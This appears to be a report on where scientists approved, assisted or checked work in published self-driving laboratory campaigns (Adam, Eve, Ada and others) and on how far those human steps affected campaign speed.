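# Where scientists approved or intervened in published self-driving laboratory campaigns, and what that had to do with speed

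## Where a person can approve work in a closed-loop campaign

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, trace the idea back several decades to chemical reactors that tuned their own settings. Combining it with machine learning is recent. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, date the first such laboratory for materials research to less than a decade before their review. They write that these laboratories had since become common in materials science, nanoscience, chemistry and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

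Scientists use these laboratories for closed-loop campaigns, which are series of experiments aimed at one goal, in which each choice depends on earlier results. In combinatorial chemistry, by contrast, researchers design the whole set of experiments before the first one starts (Roch, Häse and colleagues, 2020, *ChemOS*).

Adesiji and colleagues define a self-driving laboratory as one that selects and performs experiments "without human intervention", while Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, allow "minimal human input". *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) excludes, strictly speaking, any system that needs a person to finish the cycle of planning and experiment. In practice, people choose the goal and fill the bottles, and in some campaigns they also veto recipes or repeat the key result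 by hand. Checking the literature for whether campaigns with fewer approvals run faster, as seems natural to expect, requires first separating approvals from the other work people do.

### One round of an imagined campaign

An imagined campaign can illustrate the steps, using chemistry and sizes from the worked example in *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory's goal is to find the mixture in which an enzyme, glucose oxidase, works fastest. The enzyme oxidises glucose, which yields hydrogen peroxide, and a second enzyme, horseradish peroxidase, uses the peroxide to turn another reagent blue-green. The laboratory scores each mixture by how quickly the colour appears.

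A person can next approve the candidate space, the set of experiments from which the software may choose. Here, the space is defined by four concentrations (the two enzymes, the glucose and the colour reagent), each with a lower and an upper limit. Setting those limits requires some knowledge of chemistry, because too little horseradish peroxidase would limit the reaction rate, and the colour would no longer measure the enzyme of interest.

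The software then chooses sixteen opening mixtures, spread across the space because it has no results to go on. Maroulis and colleagues used sixteen because their liquid handler could manage no more in one step. Each mixture is a set of four numbers, which the software has to turn into a recipe that specifies which liquids to add, how much of each, and in what order. Glucose starts the reaction, so it goes in last to keep the wells' start times close together.

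A robot carries out the recipes. In the worked example, it is a pen plotter fitted with a needle instead of a pen and connected to a syringe pump. A plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs every fifteen seconds for two and a half minutes, and the software converts each curve into a reaction rate. The software adds the new rates to its data, updates its model of the candidate mixtures and picks six more to test. These six form a batch, or round, which is a set of experiments chosen and run together before their results guide the next choice. Maroulis and colleagues stopped after four such rounds. An imagined laboratory that did the same would have run forty reactions.

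### How the software chooses

Active learning means choosing the next experiment for what it is expected to teach or achieve, given the results so far. The software fits a statistical model, usually called a surrogate model, to the completed experiments. The model predicts the outcome of every experiment not yet done and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then scores each experiment from its prediction and uncertainty, and the one with the best score runs next. Scoring by uncertainty alone can work if the goal is an accurate map of the whole candidate space, but finding the best mixture also requires using the predicted results.

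Bayesian optimisation is a form of active learning, and Lee and colleagues call it the most widely adopted method in self-driving laboratories. The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which predicts an untried mixture mainly from the tried ones close to it and becomes less certain further away. Suppose it predicts an activity of 10 for one mixture, give or take 1, and 8 for another, give or take 4. A rule that takes the highest prediction picks the first. A rule that adds the uncertainty to the prediction scores them 11 and 12 and picks the second, because a poorly known mixture might turn out much better than expected. In a batch of six, the best-scoring mixtures may be nearly identical. One remedy is to pick the best, assume it returned the predicted value, refit the model and pick again until the batch is full.

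Snapp and Brown list six settings that an operator has to choose: the range of parameters, the measure of performance, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the method of searching for that function's maximum, and the data used to fit the model. They had run a campaign of more than 25,000 experiments over two years, changing many settings along the way.

### The stages at which a person can decide

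A closed-loop campaign has eight points at which a person can make a decision. At any of them, the decision may instead come from the software or from a default that nobody thought about.

| Stage | What is open to decision | In the glucose oxidase campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and success measure | What to improve, and which number stands for it | Speed of the colour change |
| Candidate space | Which experiments the software may choose | Limits on four concentrations |
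| Choosing algorithm | The model, the selection rule and the data behind them | Gaussian process, preference for expected improvement |
| Single recipe | Whether one proposed experiment should run as written | Volumes and order of addition |
| Batch | Whether a set of experiments should run together | The next six mixtures |
| Exceptions during the run | What to do about a failure or an odd result | A well that received too little liquid |
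| Stopping | When to end the campaign | After four rounds |
| Final claims | What the results establish | Whether the winning mixture really is the best |

Decisions at the top of the table constrain everything below them. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025), a summary of a perspective paper by Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter, places the limit of current systems at these decisions, because the systems can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot question the framework or redefine the scientific question. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, a study of droplets that separate out of a solution, describes people defining the initial search space and the algorithm selecting the experiments from then on.

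Snapp and Brown warn against letting an algorithm discard outliers, because in a search for one rare, excellent material, that material will itself look like an outlier. Anyone who judges a strange reading to be a fault and removes it also influences what the software chooses next.

At the last stage, a person has to judge whether the conclusion is true, rather than whether the equipment worked. A laboratory could run all forty reactions without a fault and still identify the wrong mixture. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes reliably executing planned operations from producing claims that survive scrutiny, and notes that evaluations tend to measure execution although most of the value lies in the claims.

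### Permission, labour and checking

Papers use "human intervention" for very different acts. A table of autonomy levels in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* marks one level by human set-up and supervision and the next by human help with unexpected conditions. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, call a system "semi-closed-loop" if a researcher has to take measurements after the experiment or reset part of the apparatus before work can continue. A laboratory could meet that description even if no one were ever asked to approve its work.

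Four kinds of act need separate names.

- Sign-off: a person has to agree before work can continue.
- Physical assistance: a person refills, moves samples or repairs equipment, and gives no permission by doing so.
- A manual step: a person does part of the experiment itself because the robot cannot, for instance preparing a plate of reactions or taking a measurement on a separate instrument.
- After-the-fact checking: people test the system's claims once the experiments are over. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) mentions an early case, the robot scientist Adam, whose conclusions researchers also confirmed by hand.

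A step is a sign-off if work halts unless a person acts, and the person's action is to give approval. A stop button does not qualify, because the campaign continues unless someone presses it. A software check meets neither condition, however strict it is. For example, a program that prevents the same sample from being measured twice enforces that limit without anyone's input.

Refilling a powder bottle does not count as approval, even if the robot stands idle until somebody comes, because that person does not judge the next experiment. Volk and Abolhasani give an example from their own work, a microdroplet reactor that needed a freshly made starting chemical every two days but could otherwise run continuously for a month. They count this as two days of unassisted running and up to a month of assisted running. A month-long run would need about fifteen fresh preparations, all of which count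 as assistance. If the person refilling the bottle also reviewed the queue and could decline to refill it for an experiment that seemed pointless, each refill would also be an approval.

Cases where a reagent has run out are harder to classify. If a chemist must approve every recipe before the robot starts and rejects one because an ingredient is out of stock, the rejection is part of single-recipe approval, even though the reason was not scientific. If nobody reviews recipes and the chemist notices the shortage and removes the ingredient from the list of options, the chemist has changed the candidate space during the run, which is not an approval. If the software reads the inventory and skips the recipe itself, no person has intervened.

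Raising a budget mid-run is harder still, but it has happened. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in Toronto in which an agent, a program built around a large language model, chose which samples to measure on a chemical instrument. A researcher had approved a limit of 20 injections, each measuring one sample once. About twenty minutes later, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The change was in effect a second approval, because the agent could not have exceeded 20 injections without it. The campaign used exactly 20, so no measurement depended on the higher limit, but raising it was still a decision about stopping that a person made after the start.

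Snapp and Brown made changes during their own long campaign, and they describe such adjustments as fine tuning that can happen at any point without slowing the experiments. An operator who widens a parameter range because the best results sit at its edge has made a decision about the candidate space, but the robot never waited for it. Adjustments like these fit none of the four kinds well. They are human decisions without a sign-off, and the record of a campaign should list them that way.

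Some laboratories use what Volk and Abolhasani call a piecewise system, in which a scientist gives the results to the algorithm and takes the algorithm's choice back to the equipment. They list as one advantage that the scientist can filter out erroneous conditions along the way. Unlike simply transferring data, this filtering is effectively an approval step, but readers can't tell whether it happened unless the researchers describe a rejected experiment or a rule for rejecting one.

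### How much work one approval covers

Approval granularity is the amount of work that one sign-off covers, which can be a single experiment, a batch or a whole campaign. The glucose oxidase campaign would take forty sign-offs if each experiment were approved separately, five if each batch were (counting the opening sixteen mixtures as one batch), and one if the whole campaign were approved at once. A chemist who reads a list of six mixtures, deletes one and releases the rest has still given a batch approval, since one decision released the set. A campaign can also combine units, with one general approval at the start and a separate one for any recipe that involves a hazardous reagent.

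The units differ in number and in when approval has to come. Nobody can approve the third batch before the results of the second are in, because the software uses those results to choose it. Approvals of single experiments and batches therefore happen inside the loop, where they can keep a robot waiting, while approval of a whole campaign comes before the loop starts. How much the waiting matters depends on the experiment. An hour's delay would be long compared with a reading of two and a half minutes, but it might make little difference in catalyst research, where Scheurer and Reuter identify testing the material as typically the slowest step.

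Many teams describe no approval. They define the candidate space, start the robot and report what it found. By starting the robot, they agree in advance to anything the software may pick within that space, so this counts as one inferred approval for the whole campaign.

### Stated, inferred or not reported

Published papers vary in how fully they report human intervention, so this report gives each intervention one of three marks. It is *stated* if the researchers say that a person did it. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that humans prepared the reaction plate, approved the limits and enabled the agent. It is *inferred* if the researchers don't say so but their methods require it. For example, a robot with no means of opening a new bottle must have had help with the bottles. Everything else is *not reported*.

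*AI for Science in Space* describes CAMEO, a system that chose X-ray measurements on collections of materials. The materials were made before the system started choosing, outside its loop. This description does not show whether a person approved each measurement.

Autonomy labels don't show where a person approved work. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, at the top of its autonomy scale, with a scientific loop that runs "entirely independent of human supervision". Even if this is accurate, it describes only the loop, not who picked the targets or who checked the products. The term "self-driving" doesn't help either, since some definitions already assume that no people are involved. Volk and Abolhasani ask laboratories to report seven performance measures, including the degree of autonomy and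 the assisted running time, but none of them distinguishes approving work from doing it, so a team could report all seven without saying who approved what.

Snapp and Brown write that in most campaigns published by 2023, meaningful human interaction ended with the set-up, apart from restocking. They are experienced operators, so their view carries some weight, but it does not establish what happened in any single campaign. A brief account of their own two-year campaign might easily have left out every setting they changed. Where a team does not mention approvals, this report therefore marks them "not reported", even if "none" looks like the obvious reading.

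## Adam and Eve: people set up the problem and checked the findings

Adam was a laboratory robot for yeast genetics that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005. It combined a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers, plate readers and three robot arms with software that proposed hypotheses and planned experiments to test them. The group called it a "robot scientist" and published its main results in 2009. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that Eve set the pattern for the self-driving laboratories that followed, although that name caught on later. With both robots, people made most of the decisions before the experiments began and did most of the checking after they ended.

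### How Adam looked for a missing gene

An enzyme is a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. Because yeast carries out a reaction, biologists may know that it has the enzyme without knowing which gene encodes it. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call this a "locally orphan" enzyme. Adam's method worked only if someone had already found a gene for the same enzyme in another organism.

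The software began with a computer model of yeast metabolism and listed the enzymes that had no gene assigned to them. One was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The software looked up the enzyme's genes from other organisms in KEGG, a public database, and searched the yeast genome for the most similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encoded the enzyme. The search found three candidate genes, including YER152C.

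Growth experiments can't directly show which enzyme a gene encodes, so the software used the model to predict an effect on growth. If YER152C encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should have more trouble making lysine. Adding certain nutrients should then change its growth by a different amount than it changes the growth of ordinary yeast.

Adam's robots took the strain from the freezer, grew it, and put a measured quantity of cells into small wells, some with the nutrient and some without. They did the same with ordinary yeast for comparison. For up to five days, plate readers measured the cloudiness of each well, which rises with the number of cells.

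The software turned the readings into growth curves and extracted quantities such as growth rate and the delay before growth began. It then tested whether a classifier could tell the two strains apart by their response to the nutrient, and how often a classifier would do as well with random labels. Because yeast often has several genes that can do the same job, removing one may barely slow growth. The software therefore ran many copies of each test and arranged them on the plates so that small differences would show up above the noise.

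A confirmed or refuted hypothesis could go back into Adam's model, and the next hypotheses would start from the corrected version. In its main accounts, King's group did not report how many of the published hypotheses came from a model that earlier results had changed, and they may all have come from a single pass through the database.

### What people supplied before the first run

People chose the question and built nearly everything that Adam used to answer it:

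- a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use);
- a database of genes and proteins involved in metabolism;
- a library of thousands of yeast strains, and six nutrients, of which the software could add up to four to a well;
- programs to form hypotheses, plan experiments, run the robots, analyse the growth curves and decide whether a difference was statistically significant.

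Sparkes and colleagues add that the group relied mainly on one database, to limit conflicting information, and corrected the model by hand wherever it noticed a conflict. The group let the software generate hypotheses only after making these corrections. That decision is the closest thing to an approval in the group's main accounts, and it covered the whole campaign. The group does not report whether anyone approved individual hypotheses, experiments or plates after that.

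King's group wrote in 2009 that, once all this was in place, "no human intellectual intervention is necessary" to run cycles of simple hypothesis-led experiments. The claim covers only the cycles, which followed years of intellectual work on the model and the programs, and it does not rule out physical help. It also describes only what was necessary, so a scientist may still have looked at the results each morning and stopped a run that seemed pointless.

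*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Adam's model, assays, search space and hardware as things that people engineered in advance. *Automating the practice of science*, a review of closed-loop systems, includes a diagram of Adam that puts the knowledge and processes supplied by human researchers in dashed boxes. King's own table lists Adam's main limitation as its restriction to "a narrow, highly structured biological domain".

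King's group itself raised the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. The objection draws on Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. The group accepted that the new knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial, because the genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase had been a puzzle for about 50 years.

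People had fixed the form of every answer Adam could propose, which was that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme. Adam could not have proposed that a gene regulates other genes, for instance, because its model had no way to express that. But people didn't know which of the possible answers were true.

### What a technician did, and how fast Adam ran

A technician periodically added laboratory supplies and removed waste. Adam could run for a few days without anyone, but King's group called its hardware and software "brittle" and advised having a technician nearby in case of problems. The group also wrote that the artificial intelligence programs did not yet work together seamlessly. Someone may therefore have had to start programs or pass files between them, but the group's main accounts do not report who did this or how often.

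Sparkes and colleagues acknowledge that people were still better than Adam at noticing a badly placed plate, a flaw in the plastic or a faulty instrument. Adam's software could handle noise, contamination and gaps in the readings by comparing repeated tests. They do not report whether people threw out any runs.

The speed figure readers are most likely to see for Adam is its capacity, the number of experiments it could start in a day. King's group wrote in 2009 that Adam could design and start over a thousand new experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. Sparkes and colleagues give up to 1,000 a day, with a typical experiment lasting four days. *Representation of research hypotheses*, also from the group, gives about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day.

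Adam made 6,657,024 measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves of about 250 readings each. If each curve counts as one experiment, starting that many would have taken a little under four weeks at Adam's full capacity of about a thousand a day. The group did not say in its main accounts how many days the work took. Adam was commissioned at the end of 2005, and the group submitted its results in September 2008, so the average over the whole period was at least 27 curves a day. That period included software development and presumably long idle stretches, so the true rate during the runs lies somewhere between 27 and about a thousand curves a day.

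These figures come without a comparison to human biologists, so they do not show that Adam found genes faster than people would have. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider their robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, though they expected costs to fall as laboratory automation spread.

### What Adam found, and what the checks changed

Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 orphan enzymes. King's group counted 12 of them as new and confirmed, meaning that no earlier evidence existed for them and that a result as good as Adam's would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

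Human checks mattered a great deal for the other eight. The group searched the literature on all 20 genes and found strong evidence that six of the hypotheses were already known to be correct. Adam's software had wrongly treated those enzymes as orphans because the database people had given it was incomplete.

The group made good use of the mistake by treating the six as a positive control, a test of whether Adam could detect something true. In the group's table of results, five passed Adam's statistical test and one failed. Missing one correct answer in six is respectable for such an indirect method, though six cases are too few to estimate the rate well.

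Of the remaining two hypotheses, one also failed the test, and the other passed easily but was probably wrong. Adam's experiments supported the hypothesis that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and the odds of such a result by chance were below one in 10,000. But earlier research had shown that the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no regulation of this kind, so the software could not account for this alternative. Sparkes and colleagues count the glutaminase finding as an incorrect conclusion, but allow that the gene might have both functions. The robots and the statistics had worked properly, and people found the problem only by reading the literature.

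People also tested some conclusions in the laboratory. Growth is indirect evidence about an enzyme, so the group purified the proteins encoded by the three candidate genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase and checked in a test tube whether they catalyzed the reaction. All three did. One of these genes was already among the six in the literature, so the assays directly confirmed two of the 12 new findings. One of the two, YER152C, was the weakest of the 12 by Adam's statistics. This is encouraging for the other ten, but the group had only growth data for them when it published.

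The literature search and the assays both came after the robot's experiments, so they did not delay it. They also could not have prevented an experiment on a gene whose function biologists already knew. A person approving each hypothesis before the runs might have looked up the 20 genes and removed the six known ones, and the group would then have lost its positive control.

### How Eve screened compounds

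*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reports results from Eve, which went into service in early 2009. The goal was to find compounds that block a parasite's enzyme without blocking the equivalent human enzyme. Much of the work concerned dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that existing malaria drugs target and that is altered in resistant parasites.

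The team made three yeast strains by replacing yeast's own DHFR gene with the version from a malaria parasite, a drug-resistant parasite or humans. Eve grew the strains together in one well with a single compound and tracked each strain by fluorescence. A promising compound slows the growth of the strains with a parasite enzyme but not the strain with the human enzyme. Because the yeast is alive, the test also detects some compounds that are toxic to cells in general.

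Eve worked in three stages.

1. In mass screening, it tested part of a compound library, chosen at random, to find "hits", the compounds that appear to work.
2. In hit confirmation, it retested the hits several times and at several concentrations, because a single test gives many false positives.
3. In the learning cycles, it fitted a model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, used the model to pick untested compounds, tested them and refitted the model.

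The selection rule, a form of active learning, favoured compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. Drug developers would normally make new compounds at the third stage, but Eve had no equipment for that, so it chose from the untested part of its library.

### Who decided what in Eve's campaign

Williams and colleagues describe the division of labour between people and robot more explicitly than most teams do. People engineered the assays and defined the learning problem, and this was "the extent of human intellectual effort". People also maintained the robot, its supplies and the yeast stocks. In *Eve*, a poster by Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, people add the yeast to the robot's dispensers by hand.

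| Decision or task | Who did it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and target enzymes | The team, which focused on neglected tropical diseases | Stated |
| Assays | The team, at about one person-month and $15,000 each | Stated |
| Compound library | The team, which used two existing collections | Stated |
| Threshold for a hit | Unknown | Not reported |
| Size of the first screen and number of rounds | The team | Inferred |
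| Compounds in each learning round | Software | Stated |
| Approval of a round before it ran | Unknown | Not reported |
| Starting some programs between steps | People | Stated |
| Enzyme tests on the leading compound | The team | Stated |

The Maybridge Hitfinder library holds about 14,400 varied compounds, selected from a much larger catalogue by applying rules of thumb about which molecules make good drugs and then grouping similar ones. The Johns Hopkins library holds about 1,600 drugs that regulators have approved, which makes it useful for finding new uses for existing medicines.

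The missing hit threshold matters because it determines which compounds go on to confirmation. In 2010, Sparkes and colleagues planned for software to monitor the screen and stop it once there were "sufficient" hits. In the campaign that Williams and colleagues describe, the first screen covered a round number of compounds, 4,800, which was a third of the Maybridge library. It is not reported whether the automatic stop ever operated or who would have decided how many hits were enough.

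People started Eve's programs by hand within the loop, but this was not an approval step. Williams and colleagues write that these manual steps were predetermined and that full automation was possible. Waiting for someone to start a program could still have left the robot idle overnight. King's 2026 table lists Eve's automation as "full", which describes the robotics more accurately than the loop reported in 2015.

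### Which learning cycles ran in the laboratory

Some of the learning cycles used real experiments, but many more were simulated. In the first laboratory test, the team gave the selection software Eve's existing screening results for 4,800 compounds and the chemical structures of the other 9,600. The software picked 96 of the 9,600 for Eve to test, and the results informed the choice of a second round. After the experiments had begun, the team used the data to compare ways for the algorithm to combine the quick first screen with the more careful later tests, and chose the one that worked best.

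The team then ran the loop with an initial screen of 4,800 compounds followed by three rounds of 96. Williams and colleagues do not report in their main text how many hits these rounds found or how long they took.

Eve made the best-known finding in the 2015 article through ordinary mass screening and hit confirmation of the Johns Hopkins library, without the learning cycles. It identified TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, as active against the DHFR of *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite. The team then tested the compound on the enzymes themselves and found that the human enzyme took about a thousand times more of it to inhibit than the parasite's. As with Adam, people confirmed an indirect result from yeast growth with a direct measurement.

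The team wanted to compare its learning method with ordinary screening over thousands of cycles, too many to run on the robot. Eve had already tested all 14,400 Maybridge compounds, so the team used those results to simulate the cycles. The software chose a compound, looked up its recorded result as if Eve had just measured it, and then chose the next. This is a sound way to compare selection methods because every method is tested on the same data. It can't show how long a live campaign would take, because looking up a result involves no incubation, refilling or waiting for a person to start the next program.

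### What Eve's cost model compared

The alternative in the cost model is brute-force screening, which tests every compound in the library and then confirms the hits. Intelligent screening stops early and accepts that it may miss some. The model calculates the difference:

net saving = cost avoided on unscreened compounds − value of missed hits − cost of the learning rounds

Somebody has to decide what a missed hit is worth, and that choice can determine whether testing only some of the compounds saves money. In an example with invented prices, screening a compound costs $1, a learning round costs $200 and a missed hit is worth $500. After an initial 4,800 compounds and 12 rounds of 96, the robot has tested 5,952 compounds and left 8,448 untested. If five hits are among the untested compounds, the net saving is $8,448 − $2,500 − $2,400, or $3,548. If a missed hit is worth $1,500, there is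 a net loss of $1,452.

Williams and colleagues therefore ran the model over a range of costs. Intelligent screening did better under most of them, and it gained most when the library was large, the compounds were valuable and the cycles were fast. In their example for *P. vivax* DHFR, the cheapest strategy was to screen between a third and a half of the library.

Eve's learning rounds used more wells than a quick single test of all the remaining compounds would have, so whether they saved money depends heavily on the price of compounds. Each compound in a live learning round needed eight repeats at six concentrations, or 48 wells, so a round of 96 compounds took 4,608 wells. Three rounds took 13,824 wells, compared with 9,600 for the single test. This somewhat overstates Eve's disadvantage, because the learning rounds also did the careful retesting that a brute-force screen would still need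 for its hits. Even so, a laboratory with cheap compounds and expensive plates might do better to screen everything.

The baseline was also easy to beat in one respect, because brute-force screening went through the library in random order. Williams and colleagues write that ordering compounds by chemical diversity should find hits faster, but they did not investigate it. They argue that savings grow in proportion to library size, assuming that a compound is equally likely to be a hit in a small library and a large one. They consider this assumption conservative because a very large library is likely to contain more near-duplicates.

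The saving is therefore a modelled difference in cost between two ways of choosing compounds on the same robot. It doesn't show whether Eve beat human chemists. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing approvals, because neither option included any. *Automating the practice of science* is imprecise when it credits Eve with compounds that "outperformed standard drug screening". In the 2015 article, the method of choosing compounds, not the compounds, outperformed standard screening in the model.

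### How the group's later robots changed human decisions

King's group later used Eve on a harder problem, improving a computer model of the diauxic shift, in which yeast that has run out of glucose starts to live on ethanol (Coutant, Roper and colleagues, 2019, *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*). Software chose 80 experiments, and the team had Eve run another 80 chosen at random from known regulatory genes. The model refined with the software's experiments predicted the growth of other strains better than the model refined with the random ones. Since both sets were the same size, this shows that the software's experiments were more informative on average, but not that the work finished sooner.

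Coutant and colleagues call the three cycles "semiautomated" and write that, unlike Adam's and Eve's, they were not fully automated. They do not list what people did between the steps. In 2024, King's group described the same work as having "automatically developed" a model, so someone who read only that description would not learn that people were involved.

The 2019 campaign also gives a rare example of what an approval step might have excluded. The software added a gene called TIS11 to the model as a possible regulator. Coutant and colleagues write that a human biologist would have left it out, because genes of its type act at a later stage than the model covers. They found its inclusion interesting because it hints that this later stage matters in the diauxic shift. This is still only a hint, but a reviewer who had to approve every addition would probably have removed the gene from the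 model.

Genesis, the group's next robot, would make such reviews impractical. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) set a goal of running 1,000 closed-loop cycles a day in 1,000 tiny bioreactors (vessels for growing yeast), with a hundredfold cost advantage over a human scientist in a standard laboratory. Approving each cycle would mean making a decision about every 86 seconds, day and night. They planned for software to allocate resources among the programs that run the experiments, and they do not report any human approval. At the time, 12 bioreactors were working, and the team had not yet fully connected them to the instrument that would analyse the yeast.

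In a more ambitious study, *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) still formed the hypothesis themselves. They proposed that a little-studied yeast gene regulates respiration, and used Eve to grow and measure the cultures. They also tried using two computer models to turn the hypothesis into detailed predictions. One model got the direction of change right for 2% of the genes it predicted would change, and the other for about a fifth. The team's broad hypothesis did better, but they had to narrow it after seeing the data.

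The group's latest system, described by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, adds large language models and connects them to formal logic, automated yeast cultivation and chemical analysis. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, the system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and the researchers chose to test those involving five of those amino acids. The language model helped design the experiments and wrote instructions for the equipment, but people still did some of the physical work.

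Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, where the group did the work, describes "minimal human intervention". Choosing the five amino acids may have taken very little time, but the choice determined which hypotheses were tested in the laboratory. It was made after the software had proposed its hypotheses and before the robots tested them, a stage at which the main accounts of Adam mention no human decision.

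## Ada and the mobile robotic chemist: people defined the search space

In the Chalmers yeast study, people chose among hypotheses the software had proposed, but two teams of chemists made their main choice before the software proposed anything. At the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, a robot called Ada made thin films for solar cells. At the University of Liverpool, a robot on wheels mixed catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. Each team decided which ingredients and conditions the software could vary, and within what limits. The software then picked the experiments, and neither team describes approving them one by one.

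### What Ada was looking for

Some solar cells contain a thin layer that carries holes, the positive charges left where electrons are missing, out of the light-absorbing material. A common material for this layer, spiro-OMeTAD, barely conducts until chemists add a dopant, in this case a cobalt salt that removes electrons from some of its molecules. Ada searched for the film in which holes move most easily. MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019), in *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, write that optimising such films often takes months.

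Measuring how easily holes move normally means building a multilayer device, which would have been far too slow for a closed loop. The team invented a substitute, pseudomobility, which is the film's electrical conductance divided by the amount of light its oxidised molecules absorb. The absorption stands in for the number of holes, so the ratio shows how well each hole moves. A film with a conductance of 120.7 nanosiemens and an absorption of 0.164 scores about 735.

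The substitute works only if there is no more than one dopant molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD. Above that ratio, some spiro-OMeTAD molecules lose two electrons, and absorption no longer accurately measures the number of holes. The team set the dopant's upper limit at this ratio, so the success measure and the candidate space depended on each other.

### How Ada made a film and chose the next one

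Ada's robot arm drew spiro-OMeTAD, a dopant and a softening additive from stock bottles, mixed them in a vial, and dripped a tenth of a millilitre onto a spinning microscope slide. A minute of spinning left a thin film on the slide. The arm held the slide in a stream of hot air for as long as the software had specified, then over a fan for three minutes to cool it to room temperature.

A camera then photographed the film, two spectrometers recorded how much light it reflected and transmitted, and a four-pin probe measured its conductance. Ada took the optical and electrical readings at seven places on each slide, which matters because films are often uneven.

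A program called ChemOS passed the resulting pseudomobility to Phoenics, a Bayesian optimisation program that started with no data about these films. Phoenics alternated between samples meant to explore poorly known combinations and samples meant to improve on the best result so far.

The team ran the campaign twice, with 35 samples each time. In the second run, the software at first concentrated on heavily doped films heated for more than 200 seconds. These films scored higher than films made with similar settings, but reached only about a third of the eventual best score. The exploratory samples then led the software to better films with less dopant and less heating.

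MacLeod and colleagues report that both runs arrived at the same optimum, about 0.4 dopant molecules per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and about 75 seconds of heating. The individual samples suggest a plateau more than a sharp peak. Eleven films scored above 700, with dopant ratios from about 0.25 to 0.47 and heating times from 34 to 76 seconds. The readings were also noisy. At a ratio of 0.337, a film heated for 72 seconds in the first run scored 427, while one heated for 70 seconds in the second run scored 701. The agreement between the runs is good evidence for the region, but the exact recipe is less certain.

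### Why the team allowed only two variables

Ada's software could change only two conditions, the dopant ratio and the heating time. The researchers told MRS Bulletin that they had restricted the search on purpose, "to illustrate the concept" (*"Ada" demonstrates capabilities of a self-driving laboratory*, 2020). They picked these two conditions because researchers who work on such devices adjust them more often than almost anything else. ASM International reported in a news item that Ada could in principle handle more variables.

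MacLeod and colleagues write that the software found the heavily doped region because it was allowed to search a wider range of doping and heating than studies of these materials usually cover. After the runs, people looked through the photographs to work out why that region existed. They saw that strong heating had made moderately doped films pull apart into droplets, while heavily doped films held together better. Chemists generally expect dopants to make these materials less stable when heated. The team hypothesizes that this dopant tolerates heat better than spiro-OMeTAD does, so a large amount of it protects the film.

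Curtis Berlinguette, one of the team's leaders, says in the Stewart Blusson Quantum Matter Institute's *Ada accelerating materials research with flexible automation and AI* that the team would probably have missed its heating result with conventional methods. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a chemist who had to approve each sample might well have rejected a heavily doped film heated for four minutes as a waste of a slide. Ada could test that film because a single approval covered a wide search space.

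### How long Ada's campaigns took

MRS Bulletin reports that each cycle took 20 minutes and that the discovery took 35 cycles and 30 hours, but 35 cycles of 20 minutes take 11 hours and 40 minutes.

The original article explains most of the discrepancy. Ada took about 20 minutes per sample while it was running, and 30 hours is an upper limit on the elapsed time of one campaign, including restocking. Ada ran out of pipette tips, slides or solutions after every seven samples, or about every 2 hours and 20 minutes, so a campaign needed four refills after the first load. The article does not break down the remaining time, which could be as much as 18 hours. A night with nobody there to refill the racks would account for a lot of it, but MacLeod and colleagues do not report one.

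Ada could have made 72 films a day at full speed, but it made at least 28 a day over the whole campaign. The team reports no approvals after the start, so approvals don't explain the difference. The team gives no measured comparison with human researchers and says only that this kind of optimisation often takes months. According to ASM International, a year passed between the start of the project and the submission of the article, so the 30-hour campaign was a small part of the total time.

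### Who started, stopped and checked the runs

| Decision or task | Who did it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The two variables and the dopant limits | The team | Stated |
| Choice of each sample | Software | Stated |
| Approval of a sample before it ran | Unknown | Not reported |
| Starting each campaign | The team | Inferred |
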